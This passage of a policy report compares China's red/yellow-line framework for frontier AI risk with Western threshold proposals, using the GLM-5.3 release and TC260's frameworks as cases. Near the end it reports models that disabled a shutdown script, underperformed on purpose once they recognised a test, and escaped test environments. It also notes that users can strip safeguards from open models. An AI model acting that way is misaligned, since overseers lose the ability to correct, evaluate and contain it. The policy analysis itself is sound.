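
The licence allows anyone to run, modify and sell services based on the model. Organisations need a security review only if they have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model to others as a service. Companies of that size are unlikely to commit cybercrime, and criminals would ignore the licence.

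Outside tests give a mixed picture of the danger from open-weight models. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and noted that users who host an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards anyway. CAISI completed that assessment on 8 July, three weeks after Z.AI released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in a joint test by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. That suggests some of the alarm about open models was premature, although GLM-5.3 scores much higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark.

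Z.AI did not assign GLM-5.3 a colour. Under the table its staff later helped to write, a model can be fully released only if even altered versions pose a broadly acceptable risk. The published evidence doesn't show that GLM-5.3 meets this requirement for cyber offence. Z.AI may have believed that the benefit to defenders outweighed the risk, but that is a different argument from saying the model was green.

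Even so, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters, as quoted by eWeek, that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of staged access in practice, but Z.AI co-wrote that account of its own conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently restricted their models with the strongest exploit skills, and organisations have to register to use them.

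### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese companies had accepted general safety duties before either version of the framework appeared. China's AI Industry Alliance published its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI signed them. An expanded version of the commitments followed at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reprints its seven commitments in full.

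Companies promise to define "realistic" baselines for safety risk and to take appropriate measures when they open-source a model, which is the commitment closest to a threshold. They also promise to run adversarial tests before each release or update and to tell the public about a model's limitations. The 2025 version added commitments to cooperate internationally and to prevent risks from frontier AI.

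A baseline of this kind could work like a yellow line, but the text doesn't require it to. Each company chooses its own baseline and need not publish it. The commitments don't list unacceptable outcomes or specify what a company must do when a model exceeds the baseline. A developer could meet the commitment by writing a lenient limit in an internal document.

Shanghai AI Laboratory helped launch the 2025 commitments in the same week as Framework 1.0, yet the commitments mention neither red nor yellow lines. The two texts may have had different drafters and purposes. Still, the omission was a missed opportunity, because companies that had already agreed to set baselines could have used the yellow lines as a starting point. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which leads the commitments, planned to follow them up through disclosure and testing. It would be useful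 for that follow-up to include publishing each company's baseline.

### Outside ratings and formal adoption

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud in its 2025 assessment. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, also found none at these three.

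| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |

The companies got some credit for signing the Chinese commitments, though one reviewer called the commitments "generic and used only as a reference". Z.AI and Alibaba also got a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. Reviewers considered Z.AI more transparent than its Chinese peers, and it was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey.

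These grades mostly measure what companies disclose. A developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would get a low grade, and the institute says it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The evidence predates Framework 2.0, the GLM-5.3 release and the companion, so Z.AI might do somewhat better today. xAI in the United States and Mistral in France also failed, and no company scored above a C+.

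The lack of published evaluations is harder to excuse for open-weight models, because users can't rely on the developer to fix a problem later. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models without presenting evaluations comparable to those of a rival that had released a similar model weeks earlier. Other companies show signs of change. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that Kimi's developer was curbing cyber offence and that ByteDance had a new safety department.

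No commercial developer appears to have formally adopted either version of the framework as its own policy. Z.AI has come closest by co-writing the companion, but that document doesn't bind the company. Z.AI could commit itself by publishing its next open-weight model's zone for each risk before release, along with the tampering tests that support each zone.

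## How the lines compare with Western threshold proposals

Western researchers have published three proposals for when the risk from an AI model becomes unacceptable that are detailed enough to compare with the Chinese framework. The first came from the Centre for the Governance of AI in June 2024. Two more followed in early 2025, one from SaferAI, which applies other industries' risk management to AI, and one from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI start from how likely a harm is, while the Berkeley proposal, like the Chinese framework, starts from outcomes that nobody should accept.

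### Limits on how likely a harm may be

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a risk threshold as the highest acceptable level of estimated risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of a harm. Under one such threshold, for example, a new AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They leave both figures open and think regulators have the best claim to choose them.

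A company could estimate the risk of a planned release, compare the estimate with such a limit, and add safeguards until the estimate is low enough. Or it could use the limit to set capability thresholds. It would build a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI capability to the eventual harm, and look for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, so that from then on it would only have to test for that level.

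Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. If an estimate exceeds a set risk limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further evaluations with outside testers.

They don't set a fixed list of risk areas, though their examples include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Whoever sets a limit must also decide which harms count towards it. A limit on harm within twelve months suits a company's yearly planning but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit on direct harm would count harm to the victims of a cyberattack but not to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

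How strict a limit is also depends on how many scenarios it covers. American regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new figure is more than three times the old one, but the total risk they accept rose only from 90 to 100 in a million.

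Campos and colleagues at SaferAI turn the same idea into a procedure. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a yearly probability of a given amount of damage. If it can't quantify the damage, it can describe a scenario and limit the probability of that scenario. For instance, it might accept no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

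The developer then chooses two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator measures the danger, usually by testing what the model can do. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for instance how often users get past them or how hard it would be to steal the model. When the model reaches a set level of danger, the safeguards must reach a matching level. If they can't, the developer must pause development until they do.

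In a fictional example, Campos and colleagues link a score of 60% on CyBench, the capture-the-flag benchmark, to "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft. The combination is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A developer that accepted only a 0.1% chance would need better security or would have to act at a lower score. Campos and colleagues admit that such links are still difficult to establish.

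They suggest asking experts to connect test scores with harm. For example, experts might identify which task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Scores on a test made up of such tasks would have a real-world meaning, whereas the capability scores in the 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues only show how a model compares with the others tested.

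SaferAI's procedure has no fixed list of areas either. A developer starts from published catalogues of AI risks and may leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or doesn't apply. Testers then look for risks that nobody has listed. Under the rule for leaving out risks, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI would have had to justify having no red line for accidents.

### Limits on what may happen

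In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) define intolerable risks broadly, to include harm to public safety, human rights, equality, the economy or a society's values, whether it comes from deliberate misuse, a system failure or an unintended chain of events. Their proposal covers eight areas, with one or more sample thresholds for each.

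| Area | Sample thresholds in the Berkeley proposal |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful than existing sources for planning and carrying out an attack |
| Cyber operations | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or opens up new targets |
| Model autonomy | It can copy itself, carry out critical steps in improving AI models, substantially speed up AI research, or help develop lethal autonomous weapons |
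| Persuasion and manipulation | It makes fraud more effective than existing methods do, or produces misinformation that causes immediate severe harm |
| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators |
| Toxic content | It produces illegal material on request, or its output is strongly linked to large-scale violence |
| Discrimination | Its bias exceeds industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes |
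| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace so many jobs, without adequate support for workers, that large groups fall into poverty |

Raman and colleagues want governments and developers to add probabilities and amounts to these descriptions. They offer templates with blanks, such as a limit on misinformation whose reach grows by "x%", and say they don't draw the red lines themselves. They use "substantial" to mean more than detectable, because they don't want to punish a developer whose careful tests pick up a small effect.

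They are more specific about the margin of safety. They recommend setting a threshold where an increase in risk is substantial, before it becomes severe. For a model whose weights will be public, they suggest about halfway to human expert level. They also recommend applying some thresholds to the model without its safeguards, since users can get round them and further training can remove them.

Uncertainty in the test results needs its own margin. Suppose a study finds that a model raises beginners' success at a dangerous task by 8 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2 to 14, and the threshold is 10. When the average is below the threshold but the top of the range is above it, as here, Raman and colleagues call for a larger study to narrow the range.

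The response to crossing a Berkeley threshold depends on the risk. If a model could help with weapons, the developer might have to halt its development or release. For misinformation, the developer might only have to restrict the model's uses or add safeguards. Raman and colleagues are stricter about the intolerable outcomes themselves, which they think no benefit can justify.

### The four schemes compared

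| Feature | Chinese framework | Centre for the Governance of AI | SaferAI | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of limit | Unacceptable outcomes (red) and early warnings (yellow) | Likelihood and severity of harm, used to set capability thresholds | Risk tolerance, with paired indicators for danger and safeguards | Mainly capabilities and effects that could lead to intolerable outcomes |
| Probabilities | Developers estimate likelihood, but no figure separates the zones | Essential, with the figures left open | Essential, with sample figures | Recommended, with blanks in the templates |
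| Areas covered | Cyber offence, biology, chemistry, persuasion, loss of control | No fixed list | All known risks, unless scientists agree to exclude one | Eight, including discrimination and job losses |
| Margin of safety | Lower thresholds for open weights, by an unspecified amount | Depends on how cautious the people setting the limit want to be | Tests must estimate the most a model could do | Threshold at "substantial" risk; about halfway to expert level for open weights |
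| Early warning | Yellow line | Optional second limit below the first | Danger levels that developers forecast before training | Small increases lead to closer testing |
| Persuasion | Own red line | No sample limit | No sample limit | Harm from fraud or misinformation |
| Loss of control | Own red line | No sample limit | Monitoring and containment from training onwards | Thresholds for autonomy and, separately, deception |
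| Response to a crossing | Yellow: stronger safeguards. Red: suspend development and/or deployment | Add safeguards, test further, or notify the board or regulator | Meet the safeguard target or put development on hold | Varies by area, from extra precautions to a halt |

### One coding model under each scheme

The hypothetical coding model from the discussion of the zones shows how these differences would affect a decision. Without safeguards, it wrote working exploits for 20 of 50 known vulnerabilities but failed against simulated networks with active defenders. With identity checks and a monitor in place, testers obtained only two of the exploits. Suppose it also scores 65% on CyBench and the company's protection against theft is at level 2.

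Under the Chinese framework, the model is yellow, and the company may offer it to verified customers.

If the company had adopted the fictional SaferAI rule, it would have to pause development until it improved its security. The score of 65% is above 60%, so the rule would require security level 3. The identity checks and the monitor wouldn't help, because a thief would get the model without them.

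To illustrate the Centre for the Governance of AI's approach, suppose the regulator allows at most a one-percentage-point increase in the yearly chance that criminals cause $500 million in damage. Forty gangs try to use the model each year. With the safeguards off, each has a 10% chance of getting an exploit it needs and couldn't have written itself. A gang with such an exploit has a 5% chance of getting past the defenders, and a gang that gets past them has a 20% chance of causing that much damage.

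Multiplying the three figures gives each gang a 0.1% chance of success. If the gangs' results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3.9%, well over the limit. The safeguards block 90% of the exploits, which lowers that chance to about 0.4%. The company can release the hosted model, although Koessler and colleagues would want it to also consider its capability tests.

Evaluators could disagree about whether the model crosses the Berkeley threshold. The vulnerabilities are already known, so the model isn't creating novel attacks, but cheap exploits might let gangs attack small clinics that weren't worth the effort before. The threshold covers new targets only if they significantly change the threat landscape, which is a matter of judgement. If evaluators decide the threshold has been crossed, the safeguards may not count in the company's favour.

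| Scheme | Hosted model | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese framework | Release to verified customers | Restricted or staged release at most |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Within the limit at 0.4% | Over the limit at 3.9% or more |
| SaferAI | On hold until security improves | On hold, since protection against theft ends with release |
| Berkeley | Depends on how much the new targets matter | Over the threshold if experts can write fewer than 40 of the exploits |

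All four schemes would probably stop the company from simply publishing the weights. The 40 in the last row comes from the halfway rule, because the model's 20 exploits would be more than half of the experts' total if the experts could write fewer than 40.

The schemes differ on the hosted model because they weigh its safeguards differently. The Chinese framework and the Centre for the Governance of AI give the company credit for the monitor, and Berkeley may not. SaferAI would give credit for it against misuse but not theft. A company that looked only at the framework's yellow safeguards could overlook theft, because those safeguards deal with customers.

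### Differences in wording and in substance

Some of the apparent contrast comes from vocabulary. Western writers used the term "red lines" for company policies before Framework 1.0. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a red line is a point at which the risk is too high to continue scaling or deploying a system, and a developer that reaches it must pause. A red line in this sense is a finding about a model, whereas a Chinese red line is in principle a real-world outcome. In practice both lead to much the same decision, because a developer has to judge that outcome before it happens.

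Like a capability threshold or a SaferAI risk indicator, the yellow line marks the point at which the developer should strengthen its safeguards. The three zones also closely resemble those in Koessler and colleagues' paper, where a lower and an upper limit separate risks that are acceptable as they are, acceptable with specified measures, and unacceptable in all circumstances.

E-T-C analysis resembles American practice too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reproduces a table in which Meta lists outcomes, threat scenarios and enabling capabilities. One outcome is a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, and its enabling capability is reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. This entry could fit into the framework almost unchanged, with the break-in as the red line. Meta calls these limits risk thresholds even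 though they include no probabilities.

The two frameworks differ in substance on self-replication. In the Berkeley proposal, Raman and colleagues accept that self-replication could be a red line but want the intolerable-risk threshold set several levels below it. The reasoning models that reached only the yellow zone for self-replication in the 2025 Chinese tests would already have passed that threshold.

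Taken literally, the Chinese wording on biology is stricter than Berkeley's. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one red line from Framework 1.0 as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The quoted wording doesn't specify how much lower or compared with what. Berkeley's threshold requires the model to be substantially more useful than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. If a model only saved a would-be attacker an afternoon of library research, it would cross the Chinese line without meeting Berkeley's threshold.

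The laboratory put no model in the red zone, so it can't have applied its line that literally and must have had some larger effect in mind. A stated baseline like Berkeley's would show readers what that effect was. The wording also blurs the framework's own distinction between a harm and the steps towards it, because lowering barriers is only a step towards a biological attack.

Berkeley's persuasion threshold is harder to reach than the Chinese yellow line. Chen and colleagues counted a significant change of opinion as successful persuasion, and most models fell in the yellow zone. Raman and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its o3-mini model could write arguments about as persuasive as those of humans, but they treat this as a reason for concern rather than a crossing of their threshold, which requires more effective fraud or immediate severe harm. The two positions are compatible if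 the yellow line is meant as an early warning, but they would produce very different lists of models to worry about.

Berkeley's proposal also covers a wider range of harms than the red lines in Framework 2.0, which don't include discrimination or job losses. Its first draft, in November 2024, covered only deliberate misuse. After workshops and a new draft of the European Union's code of practice, Raman and colleagues added discrimination, job losses and other harms that build up gradually. They worried that a focus on advanced capabilities would distract from harms that existing systems cause. China's official framework from TC260 covers more everyday harms, so Framework 2.0's narrower list leaves less of a gap than it would in the United States.

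Both the Chinese and Western schemes consider societal resilience, so they differ on it less than they seem to. Raman and colleagues note that a rich country might withstand infrastructure damage that would be catastrophic elsewhere. They also suggest setting limits earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because defenders can patch software faster than they can build physical defences. The Chinese companion document on open-weight models goes further by including resilience in the rule for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold.

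### What the Chinese documents take from Western work

The clearest link to Berkeley is in the open-weight companion, where Tse and colleagues cite Raman and colleagues when explaining why open-weight models need a different margin of safety. The companion leaves out Raman and colleagues' suggested figure of halfway to expert level, so it gives developers a less definite answer than the cited work about how far to lower a threshold.

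Tse and colleagues also differ from Berkeley on marginal risk. They see little added risk in a model that only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. Raman and colleagues call it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the previous one, because small increases in risk add up. The companion's periodic review of cumulative risk partly addresses this objection, but it happens after the weights are already public.

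For societal resilience, the companion draws on a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI about how societies can adapt to advanced AI. Markus Anderljung co-wrote both that paper and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. But the companion's chapter on thresholds cites neither Koessler and colleagues nor Campos and colleagues, whose proposals centre on probability. The companion therefore adopts Western ideas about margins and resilience but not the numerical limits.

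Unfamiliarity with the Western proposals is unlikely to explain why the framework leaves out numbers. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and Jessica Newman of Berkeley all helped write *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and Murray and Newman also helped write their own organisations' proposals. Tse is also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Zhou proposed his yellow warning line one month after Koessler and colleagues described stacked limits, but the similarity alone doesn't prove that he borrowed the idea, because regulators in other industries had used two-level limits for decades. Yang and colleagues acknowledge two sources, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the Beijing dialogue.

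### Company policies and the EU code in 2026

Company practice is closer to the Chinese lines than to SaferAI's numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm partly as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is more precise about severity than the published Chinese definitions. But the definition sets no maximum probability, and OpenAI judges the risk through a "holistic" assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that company frameworks differ in their risk tiers, in how often they require tests, and in how much room they leave between a test result and a threshold. The European Union's code of practice pushes companies towards a clearer decision. Its second draft, which Raman and colleagues quote, asked them to state when they would not proceed with a model because they couldn't keep its risk below an unacceptable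 level. The code requires companies to set thresholds but lets them propose their own. In METR's sample policy for a hypothetical developer, which is based mainly on the code's safety chapter, the developer analyses a risk and then decides in a separate step whether to accept it. Chinese developers are mostly absent from this practice. None of the twelve published policies that METR lists comes from China, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* names 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI among the companies that had promised a policy but not published one.

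### Whether the lines should have numbers

The main advantage of a numerical limit is that a company must commit to it before it knows the result. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide afterwards that the remaining risk is acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues think a limit set in advance makes that harder. The Chinese framework also has developers set thresholds before they analyse a model, but they can reinterpret a phrase such as "significant shift in opinion" more easily than a number.

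With numerical thresholds, a company can also compare risks across areas. If it accepts a 1% yearly chance of a disaster from cyberattacks and a 0.01% chance of an equally bad one from biology, it should probably spend its next safety budget on reducing the cyber risk. It couldn't set that priority just from knowing that two models are in the yellow zone for different risks.

Campos and colleagues add that without a stated tolerance, risk can keep rising as capabilities improve and safeguards fall behind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that in public debate, defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept.

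The objection to all this is that the estimates are poor. In the example of the 40 gangs, the hosted model passed with a total risk of 0.4%. The least certain figure was the 5% chance that a gang gets past the defenders. If the true chance is 15%, which nobody could confidently tell from 5% before release, the total rises to about 1.2% and the model fails.

Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking an estimate into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might judge how likely an attacker is to obtain the organism and another how likely they are to release it successfully. No single assessor could then easily bias the final figure, but the method doesn't correct errors that arise because all the assessors lack the same knowledge. If five assessors each give a probability twice as high as the true one, the final estimate will be 32 times too high.

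Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about attackers and weak points in national defences. A good estimate needs both kinds of knowledge, so a company can't produce one alone. Scenario-based lines have the same problem, though, because an evaluator using E-T-C analysis must also judge the threat source and the environment.

A company might also produce an artificially low estimate to stay under the limit. Regulators could check the calculation, but they would need enough expertise to redo it. Using a scenario without a number wouldn't prevent this, since a company can just as easily claim that its model doesn't make the scenario feasible. With a calculation, outsiders can at least see which assumption to challenge.

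People may never agree on the right number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people varied by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries. That range makes it hard to borrow a figure for AI, but regulators can see the disagreement only because these industries use numbers. Two companies that both promise to avoid "catastrophic" cyberattacks may differ just as much in the risk they accept without anyone noticing.

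The case for scenario-based lines is partly practical, since developers can use them today and people who disagree about the odds of an outcome can still agree that it must not happen. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines in Beijing, which would have been much harder if they had needed a probability for each. Scenarios also cover harms that are hard to quantify. Raman and colleagues warn that relying only on probabilistic assessment would draw attention to dangers that can be meaningfully estimated, which do not include loss of control.

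Limits based on scenarios without probabilities can be too strict or too lenient. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies that consider only whether a harm is possible may set limits that are too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have good defences. The framework reduces this risk by considering the environment and resilience. It does less to prevent the opposite error, in which evaluators agree that an outcome is terrible but assume, without saying so, that it is too unlikely to matter.

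Raman and colleagues propose that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on whether a model crosses a threshold. The Chinese lines probably fail this test, as the fraud example suggested. SaferAI's indicators would come closer to passing, because anyone can compare a CyBench score with 60%. But evaluators could agree on the score and still misjudge the danger if the experts linked that score to the wrong level of risk.

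Campos and colleagues let developers who can't measure severity describe the harm in words and limit only its probability. This seems to be the best option for now, and it would require little change to the Chinese lines. The red line for cyber offence could still describe simultaneous attacks on strategic targets, but add that releasing a model must not raise the yearly probability of such attacks by more than, say, one percentage point. The laboratory could keep its current tests and use them as evidence when estimating that increase.

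The estimate should be a range, and the developer should compare the top of that range with the limit. If evaluators estimate an increase of between 0.2 and 1.8 points, the model would not pass yet, but the developer could add safeguards or gather better evidence. This rule would give the developer a reason to reduce the uncertainty instead of hiding it. While estimates remain this rough, exceeding the limit could lead to outside review, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, instead of an automatic ban.

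All three Western proposals would leave the choice of figure mainly to governments, and Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds. Campos and colleagues want each developer to publish its own risk tolerance until a regulator acts. Shanghai AI Laboratory could do that for the models it builds without waiting for other companies to agree.

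## What the framework shows about Chinese expert views on tolerable risk

A risk is tolerable if people would accept it for some benefit, as long as someone keeps it under control. The framework separates AI risks that a developer may take from ones it may not. This may be a sign of what Chinese experts would tolerate, but a limited one, because only two organisations wrote the framework and both have close international ties.

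### What one document can support

The framework is most reliable as evidence of its authors' views. They would not accept large cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks, mass manipulation or loss of control, but they would tolerate a model that shows early signs of these dangers if its developer controls who can use it and how.

This is harder to extend to other Chinese experts. Concordia AI specialises in AI safety, and people who choose to work there probably worry more about catastrophes than the average Alibaba engineer. Shanghai AI Laboratory is closer to China's research establishment, but it depends on state support, so its staff have a reason to stay close to official policy whatever they privately think.

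The framework's intended readers may also have influenced its content. The two organisations launched it around an international conference, and Concordia AI explains it to foreigners in an English newsletter. Authors who want foreign partners have a reason to use ideas those partners already know. The labels for the three zones match those used by British safety regulators, and the laboratory's researchers acknowledged that their yellow line builds on Anthropic's policy.

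Borrowing makes agreement between a Chinese and a Western document weaker evidence than it looks, because the Chinese authors may not have reached the view independently. They may still hold it sincerely.

What experts say also differs from what they would accept. Two experts can both sign a statement that a catastrophe is unacceptable even if one would accept a far higher chance of it than the other. Decisions that cost money are better evidence of what people would accept. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which suggests that it took the risk seriously enough to accept a short delay but not to keep the weights private.

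Better evidence would come from people with other employers who were writing for Chinese readers, ideally before Framework 1.0 appeared.

### The scientists' statements of 2024 and 2025

The Chinese and Western scientists who agreed on five red lines in Beijing did so in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Western signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Among the Chinese ones were Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu. They wrote that no AI system should:

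- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines

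The scientists gave no probabilities, and words such as "substantially" and "serious" can be read as setting different limits. Their line on self-replication seems stricter than the framework's, because they objected to the ability itself, which counted only as a yellow-zone warning in the 2025 tests.

Hinton, Yao and Russell also signed the Shanghai statement of July 2025, along with some of the laboratory's researchers. The signatories asked developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before deploying it, and asked governments to agree on red lines that others can verify. The first request implies a limit on the uncertainty they would tolerate. If tests can't settle whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer would have to wait, even if no one has proven the model dangerous.

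These statements are a poor check on the framework because both organisations behind it drew on the Beijing list. But the signatures show that some of China's most senior computer scientists agree with those organisations.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which is based on dozens of interviews, traces this network to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures later took part in the 2023 summit in Britain and signed an American non-profit's statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Members of the network then set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, in which Yao is a leading figure and Shanghai AI Laboratory is a member.

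Singer and colleagues think these experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. They are less sure about the government, which probably supports the association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. They also point out that academics are often the main channel for policy ideas in China's system of government. So even if the network's views are not typical of Chinese experts, they may still shape what the state eventually does.

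### An official framework written mainly for Chinese readers

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a better test, because it had many more contributors and a different purpose. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read version 2.0, from September 2025, as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided work on the framework. The acknowledgements list government-linked technical bodies, universities, research laboratories, Alibaba and Huawei.

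Sheehan and Singer conclude that the document is mainly for readers in China. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the United Nations meetings a week later, and it had followed version 1.0 within four months with a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. However, both versions came with an official English translation and call for international cooperation, which is some evidence against this view. If Sheehan and Singer are right, TC260's drafters had less reason than Concordia AI to write what foreigners wanted to read.

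Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. It warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also calls for circuit breakers that could shut a system down in an extreme situation. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes from version 1.0.

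A list of thirty risks doesn't show which ones matter most to the people in charge. Sheehan and Singer note that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far. They expect that to continue, and they judge that China emphasizes the opportunities of development more than the risks, in both rhetoric and practice.

The official framework isn't fully independent of the laboratory either. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, wrote a commentary on version 2.0 for the regulator's website. According to China Daily, he described the framework's aim as guarding the "bottom line" of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

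### From version 2.0 to version 3.0

TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's data and technology centre among the drafters, along with research institutes and companies.

The treatment of loss of control has become more concrete with each version. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the earlier versions. In 2024, the drafters wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. In 2025, they added that such an AI might emerge after a sudden leap in intelligence, and they made preventing loss of control one of their principles.

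TC260's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) also cites reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script to continue its task, models that did badly on purpose once they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems. These are close to the behaviours that Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for under loss of control. The TC260 document also warns that AI systems have begun to speed up their own improvement, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads.

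The other large change concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Version 3.0 has a separate appendix on managing their risks and a section on robots and other AI systems with a physical body. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that an agent's online actions can now directly affect the physical world. He adds that version 3.0 isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

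TC260 also compares open and closed models more evenly than you might expect from a Chinese body with an interest in open weights. It notes that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It criticizes closed models because outsiders can't easily audit safety mechanisms designed by a single company.

TC260 still describes promoting AI innovation and development as the "first priority" (第一要务). It also calls for prompt action against risks to public rights, national security and human survival, and for research towards shared rules on catastrophic risks. It doesn't explain what should happen when the first priority conflicts with these aims.

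### TC260's five grades

Appendix 1 of version 3.0 sets out principles for grading risk. Under the main text, a grade depends on where and how widely people use an AI application and how intelligent the system is. Safety measures should match the grade.

TC260 introduced this approach in version 2.0. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. TC260 used five levels again in a draft national standard of July 2026, two months before version 3.0, so version 3.0 probably keeps the same scale. Version 3.0 largely changes the emphasis. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), it puts more weight on grading, matching measures to the level of risk, and steps that companies can carry out.

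Under the draft standard, an evaluator considers how probable each risk is and how severe its effects would be, according to China Briefing, a business advisory publication. The highest result determines the overall grade.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent manage its equipment. An evaluator rates the risk to information as low, the risk to the computer network as moderate, and the risk of physical harm to patients as major. The whole application is then rated major. An average of the three ratings would understate the danger to patients.

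The official grades can't simply replace the red and yellow lines, because the two cover different risks. The risk in the hospital example is an accident, for which Framework 2.0 has no red line. A model that escapes during internal testing has no application to grade yet, but the framework's line for loss of control would cover it.

| Feature | Red and yellow lines | TC260's grades |
|---|---|---|
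| What receives a rating | A model, separately for each area of risk | An AI application, with one overall grade in the draft standard |
| Basis | Deployment environment, threat source and capability | Setting, intelligence and scale; the draft standard adds probability and severity |
| Levels | Three zones | Five grades |
| Accidents | No red line | Included, for example through physical harm |
| Consequence | Controlled release in the yellow zone, suspension in the red zone | Measures in proportion to the grade |
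| Legal force | None | None for the framework; the draft would probably become a recommended standard |

The most important difference for tolerable risk is that a developer has to stop at a red line, while neither SESEC nor China Briefing mentions an official grade that forbids an application. The official grades rank risks from small to large, and China Briefing expects that higher grades could later bring stricter filing, assessment or licensing requirements. A company could then run a high-grade application if it met those requirements, much as it can release a yellow model under the framework.

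The official system takes probability into account, which may be an advantage over the three zones. But it asks evaluators to consider probability without fixing a limit, so two evaluators could agree that an accident has a 1% yearly chance and still disagree on whether the risk is considerable or major.

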